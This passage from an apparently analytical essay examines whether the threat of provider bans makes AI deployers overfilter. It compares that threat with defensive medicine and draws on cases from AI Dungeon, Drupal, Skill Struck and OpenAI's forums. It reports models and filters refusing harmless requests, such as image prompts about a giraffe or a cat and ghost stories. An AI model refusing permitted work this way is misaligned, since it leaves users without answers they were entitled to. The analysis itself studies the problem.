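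This is to be expected if a legal standard improves the care given by doctors who fall below it without affecting the others. Doctors who are unsure what courts will demand can instead become excessively cautious. Raising a standard and increasing a penalty can therefore have different effects, even though both put more pressure on doctors.

Avoidance is harder to see in medical records than assurance, because patients whom doctors turn away may not appear in them. The number of practising doctors offers indirect evidence. Several studies in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found that caps on non-economic damages attracted or retained doctors, although others found no effect. Pesko and colleagues (2017) found that the number of doctors rose in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in low-risk ones, which supports the idea that liability had kept doctors away. But some doctors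 may have responded to expected insurance costs rather than to fear of going to court.

Newer studies that use local rates of malpractice claims often find stronger relationships than studies of legal reforms. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* (2023) found that hospitals admitted more low-risk patients in states and years with more claims. But both claims and admissions fell between 2008 and 2017. New medical guidelines or pressure to cut costs could have reduced admissions while something else reduced lawsuits, so the correlation alone does not show that fear of lawsuits caused the admissions.

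### The national cost

Mello, Chandra and colleagues (2010), in *National Costs Of The Medical Liability System*, estimated that the malpractice system cost $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4% of US health spending. Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of that, or about 2% of health spending, according to KFF Health News' *Study: Malpractice Costs $55.6 Billion Annually*. Some later writers cite the full $55.6 billion as the cost of defensive medicine, but that total also includes payments to patients and legal expenses.

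Mello and colleagues did not observe this total directly. McKnight's quotes their warning that the figures for defensive medicine rested on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations". The review *Defensive Medicine* collects other estimates, which run from $46 billion to $300 billion a year. This wide range mainly shows how much a national total depends on what someone counts as defensive.

### How deployers differ from doctors

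Doctors and deployers both weigh someone else's needs against a penalty to themselves, but they differ in the size of the penalty, the drawbacks of caution and how they make decisions. The table shows which way each difference should push a deployer's response, compared with a doctor's.

| | Doctors | Deployers | Expected response to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the penalty | Insurance covers most damages | A ban cuts the deployer's own revenue | Larger |
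| Income from caution | Extra tests often earn a fee | Refusals can lose customers | Smaller |
| Penalty for doing too little | Patients can sue over missing care | Providers rarely have reason to punish a refusal | Larger |
| Decision process | Courts hear evidence, often over years | The provider decides, sometimes within days | Probably larger |
| Alternatives | Moving to another state is costly | Some can switch models quickly | Smaller |

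Insurance complicates the comparison. Currie and MacLeod explain that claims seldom exceed a doctor's coverage. Insurers set premiums by specialty and area, so a doctor's own record hardly affects the premium. Doctors still care about lawsuits because insurance can't restore lost time or a damaged reputation, and hospitals can look up malpractice payments in a national database. The medical studies therefore mainly measure how doctors respond to these uninsured losses.

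Deployers have no established equivalent of malpractice insurance for bans, so a deployer that relies on one provider should fear a ban more than an insured doctor fears a lawsuit. A deployer that can switch models quickly has much less to fear.

Payment, however, gives doctors more reason to be defensive than it gives AI deployers. A doctor can often charge for a defensive test, and the patient has little reason to object because health insurance pays most of the bill. Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010) reports that Mello and colleagues thought changing this fee system would probably save more than changing malpractice law. By contrast, the homework app earns nothing extra from refusing a question about bleach, and it may lose a subscriber.

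An app that charges a flat monthly fee usually loses very little this way, so salaried military doctors are a better comparison for it than doctors who charge for each test. The military doctors' 5% reduction in care came from a setting where extra tests were less likely to raise a doctor's pay.

The most important difference between malpractice liability and provider bans may be the direction of the threat. Doctors can be sued for missing a tumour because they ordered no scan, but also for operating, and the birth studies suggest that these risks partly offset each other. Providers have little reason to ban a deployer for refusing a harmless question, so the threat of a ban pushes deployers almost entirely towards refusal. Such refusals resemble avoidance more than assurance, and the medical evidence on avoidance is thinner.

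Courts are not necessarily more accurate than providers. Kessler reports that only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, and that five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. But a doctor has more time than a deployer to answer an accusation. Currie and MacLeod put the average time from injury to settlement at six years, whereas a deployer can lose access to GPT-5 about a week after a warning under OpenAI's published sequence. More than 70% of malpractice claims also end without a payment.

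The likelihood of punishment is much better known for doctors than for deployers. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite data showing that 31% of US physicians had ever faced a malpractice suit. Frakes and Gruber cite a projection that 74% of obstetricians and gynaecologists would face a claim by age 45. No provider has published the chance that a rule-abiding deployer will lose access. If deployers think that chance is close to zero, they may respond less to the threat than doctors do, even though deployers have more to lose.

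There is also little reason to be cautious unless caution reduces the risk. The review *Defensive Medicine* describes a study in which doctors whose hospital patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% yearly risk of a malpractice claim, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost an average of $19,725. A doctor could reasonably conclude that extra care offers protection, although the first group might have been more skilled or worked in better hospitals. Deployers have no published figures like these on whether a stricter filter would protect their accounts.

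Finally, a doctor who orders too many scans out of fear does so one patient at a time, while a deployer can write one filter for millions of requests. If fear leads the homework app's owner to add "chlorine" to a list of forbidden words, every student who uses the word immediately loses an answer. Defensive behaviour among deployers may therefore appear as a few banned topics at some companies and none at others, rather than a small increase in refusals everywhere.

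### Why 5% is not a refusal rate

Frakes and Gruber's 5% figure measures the amount of treatment that inpatients received, not the share of patients whose care was affected by fear of lawsuits. The same immunity was associated with a 22% reduction in diagnostic tests and, in the later study, a 4% increase in caesareans, so even within one health system the result depends on which outcome researchers measure.

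Applying the 5% to AI deployers would also mean using an increase in one service to estimate the loss of another. The military result suggests that lawsuits added some care with little or no medical value, whereas a deployer that refuses a harmless question withholds something useful.

The conversion would be arbitrary, because the medical evidence gives no reason to prefer one result over another. Suppose the homework app would refuse 2% of harmless questions even if its provider never banned anyone. Care that is 5% lower under immunity is about 5.3% higher under liability, and the same proportional increase would raise the app's refusals to 2.1%. The figure for diagnostic tests would raise them to about 2.6%. Misreading 5% as five percentage points would give 7%.

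Researchers could measure the effect directly with an experiment that no one has yet published. The provider would promise a randomly chosen half of a group of similar apps, all running on the same model, that it would not ban them for a year. Researchers would then send the same harmless requests to every app. The difference in refusals between the two halves would be the deployers' equivalent of the military estimate.

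## AI Dungeon in 2021: a filter written under threat of shutdown

No one has run that experiment, so the evidence about deployers comes from individual cases. The best documented is AI Dungeon, a text game made by Latitude, a Utah start-up that had about 20 employees in 2021. A player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on a model that anyone could download. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a stronger model that OpenAI ran itself and sold access to. By early 2021 OpenAI was Latitude's only provider of language models.

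### OpenAI's demand

Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI made most customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but at first exempted Latitude. Players could write erotic stories about adults, and many did. A player who had found a security flaw in the game downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April 2021. Of a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. In February, Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, had told Utah Business that the company would rather help players avoid unwanted material than clamp down on it.

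Some players also produced stories that sexualised children. OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how they found out. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system found the stories in April and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 AI Dungeon help page, that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and that it approached OpenAI. The difference matters for judging how much of what followed was OpenAI's doing, since Latitude might have added a filter anyway if it raised the problem itself.

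According to Latitude, OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit these stories, a change Latitude supported, and gave Latitude a choice between writing its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's. OpenAI's filter also blocked sex and fantasy violence, both common in adventure games. Latitude wrote its own, and says on its help page that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

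### The April filter

Latitude switched on a test version of the filter on 26 April without telling players, some of whom began seeing the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." The next day, Latitude explained in a blog post that the test was meant to stop sexual content involving minors.

The filter also stopped harmless stories. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. The same player, playing a mother, could not hug her children goodbye before work. Walton admitted that these flags were mistakes.

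It is unclear how the filter worked. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls it a blocklist, while Latitude's blog post referred to an automated system and a "model". The laptop warning is the kind of mistake a word list makes, because it would treat "8-year-old" as a child's age whatever noun followed. Players also posted screenshots of stories that the filter should have flagged but hadn't.

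Players reacted angrily. Within about three weeks, the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6. NovelAI, a new rival built on an open model outside OpenAI's control, gathered more than 6,000 people in its chat group within days, before it had a product to test. Players were also upset about privacy, the security flaw and Latitude's silence, so these losses aren't a measure of the filter's mistakes. But they show that users can sometimes punish a deployer for refusing harmless requests. AI Dungeon's players had a forum where they could compare screenshots, whereas a student who can't get an answer about bleach probably won't complain.

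### Bans and private stories

The first version of the filter also banned players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that it had banned some of them by mistake.

Others lost their accounts over text the model had written. Latitude had *fine-tuned* its model (trained it further on extra text), and players found unsafe material in that text. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. Latitude says it then found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data, so the game kept producing passages that broke the rules.

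A game like this sends the recent story back to the model with each new turn, so the player's next request can include sentences the model wrote. An anonymous reader of Techdirt's case study commented that this triggered the automatic bans. Latitude has confirmed that it banned people for text they didn't write, but has not confirmed that this was the reason.

*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) argues that Latitude's approach put all the responsibility on players, even though its own system had helped write the stories. It adds that Latitude had not developed the underlying model, so it was unclear how anyone could audit the system effectively.

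Latitude's staff also read private stories. The company told players that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might look through the player's other stories if the flag looked correct. Some players found this worse than a refusal. One, who had written on Reddit about using the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse, told Vice that it was a therapeutic tool.

On its 2023 help page, Latitude says it had to review stories manually to remain compliant with OpenAI. In its 2021 blog post, it said the reviews were meant to improve the filter, enforce its own policies and comply with the law. Both explanations could be true, but the later one shifts more of the blame to OpenAI. Latitude ended the reviews in August 2021.

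People working for OpenAI's suppliers also read users' stories. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, about 100 excerpts from the stories appeared on the message board 4chan in May 2021. OpenAI traced them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says it did not know that OpenAI had shared the stories and had not given permission.

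Latitude also says that OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time, which delayed its announcement of the leak. If the same rule applied in April, the fact that Latitude's blog post doesn't mention a shutdown threat is only weak evidence that there was no threat.

### The August settlement

In mid-August, Latitude announced an agreement with OpenAI. Until then, a player whose text tripped OpenAI's filter could not continue. Under the agreement, the game sent such requests to models that Latitude ran itself. If a sword fight tripped the filter, for example, one of these models would continue the story, though more slowly.

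The announcement shows that OpenAI's filter was screening the game by then, although Latitude had written its own filter to avoid OpenAI's. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired in the spring that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Some of the blocking that summer therefore came from OpenAI's filter rather than from Latitude's caution.

The settlement also provides rare evidence of what a deployer would answer if it had less to fear. Once Latitude could handle these requests without OpenAI's model, it chose to answer them, and it described OpenAI's filters as going "beyond Latitude's content policies". This is good evidence that Latitude had been refusing the requests to satisfy OpenAI, though it doesn't prove that all of them were harmless.

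Latitude then moved away from relying on one provider. An undated roadmap from AI Dungeon lists a new version of Griffin, one of the game's models, based on the open model GPT-J. A stronger model, Dragon, later ran on Jurassic-2 from the company AI21, according to AI Dungeon's *What is Dragon?*. The game added two more models, Mixtral and MythoMax, in December 2023, according to AI Dungeon's *AI Versions and Updates*.

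The game's rules also loosened. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* states that Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for what they write in private single-player stories. The company still filters the model's output for content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several continuations at once, so if the filter rejects one, the player can receive another.

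This change fits Kreimer's argument that businesses censor themselves less when they can find another supplier. But Latitude also had much more time to improve its filter, and it had learned from the revolt how much harm mistakes could do. The company says players now rarely have trouble with the filters, but it has not published figures.

### How much of the overblocking came from fear

Few deployers have stated their motive as plainly as Latitude, but it did so about two years later, when it was trying to win back players and could blame a former main supplier. Its account is more believable because the company also admits its own failings on the help page, including a badly executed filter, unscreened training data and poor communication. OpenAI confirmed to Wired that it had demanded immediate action, but Latitude is the only source for the shutdown threat.

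The overfiltering consisted of the filter's mistakes about the laptops, the ballerina and the mother's children, and no one has published how often it made such mistakes. Stopping stories that sexualise children is not overfiltering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one", and Latitude had already banned players for such stories before OpenAI's warning.

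The number of complaints doesn't show how often the filter wrongly flagged harmless requests. OpenAI's website said at the time that the game attracted more than 20,000 players a day. Suppose 20,000 players each sent 50 harmless requests a day, an invented figure that gives a million requests. Players could fill a forum with screenshots whether the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, making 1,000 mistakes a day, or 5%, making 50,000.

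Fear alone doesn't explain Latitude's choice of filter. A deployer that cared only about keeping its account would have adopted OpenAI's existing, stricter filter. Latitude risked using a less strict one so that players could keep their adult stories and sword fights. It behaved more like Balkin's book publishers, who have their own reasons to defend what they print, than like an internet service provider that drops a customer at the first complaint.

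The threat seems to have caused harmless blocks mainly by making Latitude hurry. In the decision model described earlier, a frightened deployer deliberately blocks requests that carry even a small risk. Latitude intended to block only a narrow category, but wrote a filter that couldn't recognise it. With a few more months, Latitude might have avoided many of the mistakes, even under an equally serious threat.

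Some of the damage came from Latitude's own choices rather than the deadline. Latitude could have told players about the test in advance, and it had chosen its fine-tuning data long before OpenAI's demand. It presents the bans as a way to comply with OpenAI's policy, but it appears to have decided on its own to automate them.

The case partly fits the theory of collateral censorship. A provider's threat led a deployer to suppress lawful, harmless stories, and the deployer answered more requests once it could bypass the provider's filter. But this is one case, chosen because it went badly. Reporters would not have covered a company that met a similar demand with an accurate filter.

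### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, refused a similar demand from OpenAI later that year. His website, Project December, let people create a chatbot by writing a short description of its personality and one sample line of speech. One man used it to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier.

Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (September 2021) reports that Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity after a newspaper article about the man brought the site new users. Within days of the newspaper article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could train the chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. It set conditions, including an automated monitoring tool, and began to cut off Rohrer's access to GPT-3 when he rejected them. Gadgets 360 (2021) describes the choice as diluting the project or shutting it down.

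Shortly before losing access, Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of users' privacy. He also said the project had survived until then only because OpenAI hadn't noticed it.

Latitude's fear looks reasonable, since OpenAI did cut off a deployer that refused its terms. But the cutoff came about four months after Latitude launched its filter, so it can't have influenced Latitude's decision to launch it.

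Rohrer probably had less to lose than Latitude. He worked alone, had released 19 games, and had already connected Project December to two other models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Latitude had employees to pay and a game whose best writing came from GPT-3. Under the decision model, these differences would make Rohrer more likely to refuse, but money was not his only consideration. He accused OpenAI of callously destroying people's "life's work", and the alternative models were poor substitutes. His best-known chatbot, Samantha, ran on weaker models for a while before he closed it.

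Rohrer's refusal hurt people with harmless uses more than Latitude's filter did. AI Dungeon's players lost some scenes and some privacy, while Samantha's users lost the chatbot altogether. A deployer that gives in to a provider's demands may therefore serve its users better than one that resists, even if its filter makes mistakes.

Both news reports rely heavily on Rohrer's side. The Register interviewed him, but OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. Rohrer said OpenAI worried that a chatbot might encourage a suicidal person to die, and he called the idea that these chatbots could be dangerous "laughable". OpenAI's worry was a legitimate reason for some kind of safeguard. Rohrer never installed OpenAI's version, so it is unknown whether it would have blocked many harmless conversations.

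## Filters that developers add today to avoid bans

Latitude and Rohrer each had to respond to a direct demand from OpenAI. Developers today can have a filter meant to prevent a ban without hearing from a provider, because the software they build with may turn it on by default. The best-documented example is Drupal, free software that organisations use to build and run websites. Its developers discuss changes in public, so anyone can read why they added a filter and what went wrong afterwards.

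### Drupal's default

Drupal sites get AI features such as chatbots from an add-on called the AI module, which connects to AI providers. Drupal's *Moderation Call*, a guide for programmers, shows how to send the sentence "I want to kill all of them" to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. If the endpoint flags the sentence, the sample code stops with the message "Exit here, so we will not get banned".

Few developers state this motive so openly. The example also shows that such a filter can catch harmless messages, since a gardener could type the same sentence about slugs.

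The OpenAI module applies this check automatically, so no one has to copy the code. According to Drupal's *AI External Moderation*, it moderates every call before sending it to the model, and the model never receives text that the endpoint flags. The release notes for version 1.0.0 list "Add moderation as default moderation", so the default probably dates from that release, which Drupal published no later than August 2025.

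One of the maintainers, marcus_johansson, called the default "opinionated" after learning of a company whose OpenAI account blocked the moderation models. The maintainer wanted the module to work for such companies, but described turning those models off as "very bad practice since the accounts can get banned". The proposed solution was an error message that let site owners either ask for access to the moderation model or, after reading a warning about severe consequences, run a command to turn moderation off. Drupal's developers were working on what appears to be this change on 22 August 2025.

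The maintainers chose this default for accounts that belong to other people. They lose nothing when a site refuses a visitor's harmless question, but site owners might blame them for a ban. About 8,800 sites reported running the AI module in late November 2025 (Drupal, 2025). Some of them use other providers, and nobody has published how many have turned moderation off. The default is therefore good evidence that a few maintainers feared bans and that their fear could affect thousands of sites. Many of those sites' owners may never have thought about a ban.

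### Exceptions for a site's own pages

The default also caused trouble when a site processed its own articles. To let a chatbot answer questions from a site's pages, Drupal splits the pages into passages and sends each one to OpenAI. OpenAI returns an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and the site stores the embeddings in a searchable database. The OpenAI module checked every text call, so it checked these passages too.

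A Drupal user, mindbet, reported that the moderation endpoint could flag certain paragraphs during bulk loading, and that Drupal did not show which ones. Another user hit the same error and asked how to bypass the check. Moderation was "always on by default", according to the module's settings, and owners could turn it off only by writing code or editing a configuration file by hand. On 18 June 2025, Drupal credited contributors to an issue whose title described moderation as "stopping the Search API indexation".

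If one flagged passage can halt the whole job, even a rare mistake matters. If the endpoint wrongly flagged one passage in 1,000, a site with 1,000 passages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and a history museum's site with pages about war would probably have a higher chance. But mindbet did not quote or count the flagged paragraphs, so the real error rate is unknown.

The developers' first remedy was to log each flagged passage so the site's owner could find it. Then wouters_f, in *Allow skipping of moderations for some embeddings (not all)*, proposed letting a site skip the check for chosen requests. Drupal credited contributors for copying this option into its separate search module on 10 February 2026. By 24 February, Drupal had released it in versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.0-rc1 of the AI module, describing it as an option for "controlled input".

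The option did not work properly at first. A developer, ben.bastow, found that the OpenAI module still ran the check on requests tagged to skip it. The maintainer who had warned about bans, marcus_johansson, merged a fix, but scott_euser later reported places where the software still ignored the tag.

This history fits the decision model. Drupal's developers made an exception for the site owner's text but kept the default for visitors' questions. A site's own articles are very unlikely to break OpenAI's rules, and the owner notices at once when they are missing from the search index. A visitor whose harmless question disappears will probably leave, and the developers will not hear about it.

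Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* describes a newer filter that gives owners more control over visitors' questions, because they can apply it to some uses of a model instead of every request. The filter "fails closed", so it stops every chat message it receives if the owner has not chosen a moderation model and the site has no default.

GitLab, a platform for software developers, similarly narrowed its filter. Just after it added OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a developer decided that the defaults "don't make sense" for its chat feature and limited the check there to the user's initial question. GitLab did not explain why it had added the endpoint, so it is unclear whether the company feared a ban.

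### The ten-second delay for Anthropic's models

Drupal's Anthropic module asked owners to arrange moderation with another provider instead of checking every request automatically. The software for this began as an optional add-on. In *Move the external moderation module into AI Core*, marcus_johansson later proposed building it into the AI module because it was "a core feature".

Owners who did not want moderation could tick a box marked "No Moderation Needed". In a discussion that ultimike opened, the reviewer erichomanchuk explained that by ticking it, owners agreed that "without moderation they could be banned". When an owner ticked the box, the form disabled its save button for ten seconds and told the owner to read the warning. The delay did not slow visitors' requests.

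Contributors removed the delay in 2026, after 24 February, partly because it made the button unresponsive for ten seconds without explanation on one of Drupal's administration themes. They also considered the delay redundant because they had changed the box's default. The box used to start ticked, so an owner could accept the risk without doing anything, and the delay never ran. It now starts unticked, and owners must either set up moderation or tick it themselves.

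The new form requires more of an owner who wants to go without a filter, even though ending the delay looks like a loosening. The same update removed another checkbox, which had set up an older OpenAI model to screen requests to Anthropic. That model no longer worked because OpenAI had ended access to its older text-moderation models on 27 October 2025, according to toddviola (2025).

### Skill Struck's school chatbot

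Skill Struck, an education company, also runs students' messages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint before they reach Anthropic's Claude in its Chat for Schools product. In its *FAQ*, updated on 6 January 2026, Skill Struck tells teachers that the endpoint flags messages that could lead to violent or graphic content, and gives horror, death and monsters as examples. A flagged message passes if a teacher sends it directly to Claude.

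A student writing a ghost story for an English class could therefore lose an answer that Claude would have given. The comparison separates the effect of the added filter from the model's own refusals. But Skill Struck does not say how often students lose answers this way, or quote any blocked messages.

Skill Struck gives no reason for adding the filter. It may want to protect children, and schools may expect a stricter chatbot than adults would choose. It may also fear losing access to Claude, but OpenAI's classifier is a poor guide to what Anthropic will punish, and a monster story that Claude readily accepts is unlikely to endanger the account. A company might still use the classifier to protect its account because it is free and ready to use.

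The company suggests that students reword a blocked message or explain its educational purpose. This helps honest students who know to try again, but also students who want something harmful and are willing to experiment. The filter may therefore mainly stop people who give up after the first refusal.

### What developers write on OpenAI's forum

Developers describe their fears more directly on OpenAI's public forum, but these posts are weak evidence of how common such fears are. People who have just received a warning are more likely to post than those who have had no trouble, and nobody checks whether posters have left out something embarrassing.

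The fullest account of a developer reacting to a warning comes from *Need Help*, a forum discussion from November 2024. The owner of a free website with AI writing tools reported an email from OpenAI about a high volume of requests involving the exploitation or sexualisation of children. The owner suspected that a competitor was misusing the site. Other users urged the owner to add the moderation endpoint immediately. The owner did, but soon complained that it was flagging "even normal words like romantic, love, adult".

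If that account is accurate, a warning led directly to a filter that blocked harmless requests. Another participant asked for a complete example, because the endpoint's results depend on context, but the owner did not provide one. Some of the flagged requests may have combined "adult" or "romantic" with something worse. The warning concerned a serious harm, so adding a filter was sensible even if this one made mistakes.

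#### Checking everyone because the limit is secret

In *Moderations Best Practises For Consumer Apps*, stefr, a developer of a consumer app, wrote that the app at first gave every new user a high risk score, which fell as the user built up a record of harmless requests. Once the score was low enough, the app stopped checking that user's messages. The developer abandoned this plan because OpenAI did not reveal how many violations an account could have before a ban, and an app with more than 100,000 active users might exceed the limit. "So I just moderate everything," the developer wrote.

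Suppose, as an invented example, that the app's trusted users send a million requests a day and one in 100,000 breaks the rules. Without checks, ten violations a day would reach the model. If the endpoint wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, checking every request would block about 1,000 harmless ones to stop those ten. Whether that is overfiltering depends on how harmful the ten are, but the developer's stated reason was the risk to the account. In practice, few of stefr's users triggered the filter, and the app had not reached the size at which stefr expected trouble.

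The check also delays messages that it allows. The developer estimated that waiting for the endpoint added about two seconds to most requests. An app can avoid this wait by sending each message to the endpoint and the model at the same time, then hiding the model's answer if the endpoint flags the message. This protects the account less, because the model still receives forbidden requests.

#### Disagreement about whether filters are expected

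Developers disagree about whether OpenAI expects them to filter at all. In stefr's discussion, one participant insisted that developers should call the endpoint before the model unless they have their own filter. In *New feature*, a more recent discussion, one developer called the endpoint the "first line of defense". Another replied that an app for detecting toxic uploads had been sending uploads straight to an ordinary model for months, and saw no problem.

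OpenAI's written advice is consistent with both views. OpenAI tells developers who have received a warning to "consider using" the endpoint. In *Safety best practices*, it says developers may build their own filter instead, and suggests narrowing what users can enter, for example by having them choose from a list. But stefr quoted a sterner message from OpenAI's support staff, who wrote that sending unfiltered prompts "with enough policy violations" could lead to suspension or termination.

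Read literally, that message gives violations as the reason for a ban, so an app with no filter and no violations would be safe. A developer who does not know how many violations lead to a ban may still take it as an instruction to filter everything.

Developers have worried about bans for years. *Is there a risk of ban for organizations due to inappropriate user* (Ignas, 2024) is one of several similar forum discussions. Another, with about 2,600 views, is about whether users could get a GPT-3 developer banned, and a third, with about 1,800, is about whether even sending explicit text to the moderation endpoint could cause a ban. These view counts suggest some interest but do not show how many readers changed their filters.

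#### Bans despite filters

Some developers say they were banned even after adding a filter. The maker of a role-playing game wrote in *Banned with no communication/transparency even after implementing moderation endpoint* that OpenAI banned the game's account about a month after a warning. The developer had added the moderation endpoint immediately after the warning, but used it to block only sexual content involving minors, the category OpenAI had named. The game still produced other sexual and violent material. The developer guessed that OpenAI had flagged a different category, or that the original warning was an error, since the user code it cited did not match anyone in the game's database.

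Other filters are unlikely to stop the behaviour that caused the warning. In *Clarification on Using Moderation Model to Avoid Policy Violations*, a developer with thousands of users added OpenAI's moderation model in 2024 after a warning about political campaigning and lobbying. Another participant pointed out that the model scores only certain kinds of content, which don't include political campaigning. Using it could block harmless messages about violence without making another warning about campaigning less likely.

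A filter might even cause a ban. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, the developer jungwuk describes losing a ChatGPT account after connecting it to a bot that moderated a chat server. The model had instructions to delete sexual content involving children, and jungwuk at first suspected that OpenAI's system had mistaken these instructions for a violation. Later jungwuk blamed a malicious message that a translation tool had passed through the account. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and no outside source has confirmed either explanation.

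Such stories could lead other developers to add a second filter or to conclude that filtering is pointless. The decision model supports the second conclusion if bans are unrelated to what the deployer blocks, but a frightened developer has no way to check whether they are.

Some developers whose requests the provider had refused wanted to predict those refusals. In *Worried about being banned*, users of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 reported refusals for a cross-stitch giraffe, a floating cat and "a hand holding an egg". One asked for a version of the moderation endpoint that could predict what the image generator would reject. In the decision model, a filter like that harms users far less than banning a whole subject.

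The developer whose floating-cat prompt was refused spent up to $1,000 a day with OpenAI and feared that a suspension would disrupt a product launch. At first the developer ignored the errors and kept sending requests. Blocking every prompt about cats would have made little sense for a company that sells images. The company then moved to Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and reported no further refusals for the same prompts.

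### Companies suspended by mistake

Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts on 17 April 2026. Employees lost their past conversations and the connections between Claude and their other software. In its email, Anthropic cited a "high volume of signals" that broke its usage policy but did not name the rule, according to Business Today's *"Never put all your eggs in one basket," fintech CTO warns after* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic also said its team had reviewed the signals, so a human check apparently did not prevent the suspension.

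Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. Business Today reports that Anthropic called the suspension a false positive, while NDTV quotes Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, as saying that it "apparently" was one. Molina had complained publicly on X, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude, stopping 60 employees dead in* (2026) says it is unclear whether Anthropic acted on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity.

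Molina advised other companies to have more than one AI platform so that work could continue if one failed, although staff would need training on each, and connecting the platforms would take time and money. He did not recommend more filtering. In the decision model, a second provider reduces the loss from a ban, whereas a filter reduces the chance of one. Molina did not know which rule Belo had supposedly broken, so he did not know what a filter should block.

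Belo is an imperfect comparison for a deployer. The reports describe employees using Claude for their own work and do not mention a product that let Belo's customers send requests to it. A company in that position can tell its employees to be careful, but it has no messages from strangers to screen. The homework app might respond to the same suspension by adding both a second provider and a stricter filter.

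In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, described a similar suspension that affected about 70 users soon afterwards. The employee wrote that a ban without a warning "makes every move dangerous", and concluded that the company could not avoid the cause without knowing what it was. The employee wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had led to the suspension. The guess was reasonable because fertiliser can be an ingredient in explosives, but an agricultural company can hardly stop discussing it.

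The company's API account kept working, although its administrators could no longer see their usage or bills. If the company had sold a product built on Claude, that product might have stayed online while staff were locked out. Suspending employees' accounts therefore does not always cut off an organisation's end users. The employee's report is also unverified, and Anthropic had not replied to the company when the employee posted it.

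### Five responses to the threat of a ban

No one appears to have published surveys or interviews asking deployers how the threat of a ban affects their filters. The table therefore compares how well the known cases support each response, but it cannot show which response is most common.

| Response | Main examples | Fear of enforcement as the motive | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a filter | Drupal, stefr's app, AI Dungeon | Stated by the developers | Strongest, though without a rate |
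| Banning a topic | FoloToy's tighter limits | Mixed with bad publicity | Weak |
| Banning users | AI Dungeon | Stated by Latitude | One well-documented case |
| Switching or adding providers | AI Dungeon, the image company that moved to Azure | Stated or strongly implied | Moderate |
| Doing nothing | The developer in *New feature* | Saw no problem | Weak and hard to observe |

Added filters are easiest to find because programmers record them in code and documentation. The evidence that these filters exist is much better than the evidence that they block too much. Drupal's users and the owner in *Need Help* complained about blocked content, but none of them counted the harmless requests their filters stopped.

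The weak evidence for topic bans is more surprising, since the decision model predicts them when a provider's mistakes cluster in one subject. Deployers may rarely need topic bans, because the moderation endpoint already lets them block a broad category such as violence. They may also prefer to keep a ban quiet. A homework app could tell its chatbot to avoid chemistry through private instructions that neither students nor researchers would see.

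Banning individual users could protect a developer's account without affecting everyone else's requests. Participants in both *Need Help* and the discussion about political campaigning suggested scoring users by how often their messages looked suspicious. But one participant in the campaigning discussion doubted that sending OpenAI a code for each user had ever protected a developer from a bad user, and AI Dungeon's mistaken bans show how much a single error can harm the person affected.

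Switching providers is better documented than topic bans, but Molina's recommendation doesn't show that Belo followed it. According to NDTV, one person who replied to Molina said all of their products could already run on different models. Companies that can switch models have less reason to filter defensively, and a study of strict filters alone would miss them.

Deployers who have no filter are probably the most under-represented, because people seldom post about a problem they have not had. The owner in *Need Help* had no filter until OpenAI sent a warning. Others may run for years without one because their users behave, they have never read the policy, or the provider has not noticed.

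## How much blocking comes from other causes

An app with no filter of its own still refuses some harmless questions, because the model declines them or the provider's classifier stops them. A deployer's fear of a ban can therefore explain only the additional refusals that the deployer introduces.

Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmless chemistry questions directly to a model, which refuses four. The researcher then sends the same questions to a homework app built on that model, and the app refuses those four and three more. The app's owner caused at most three of the seven refusals, so fear of the provider accounts for at most three. It may account for fewer, because some of those three may come from a wish to protect children or from a poor filter.

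No one has published figures for a real app showing how much blocking comes from causes other than the deployer's fear of provider enforcement. But researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests and how often filters flag harmless text. These rates give a rough idea of how much blocking is left over that could be due to fear.

### Refusals by the model and its provider

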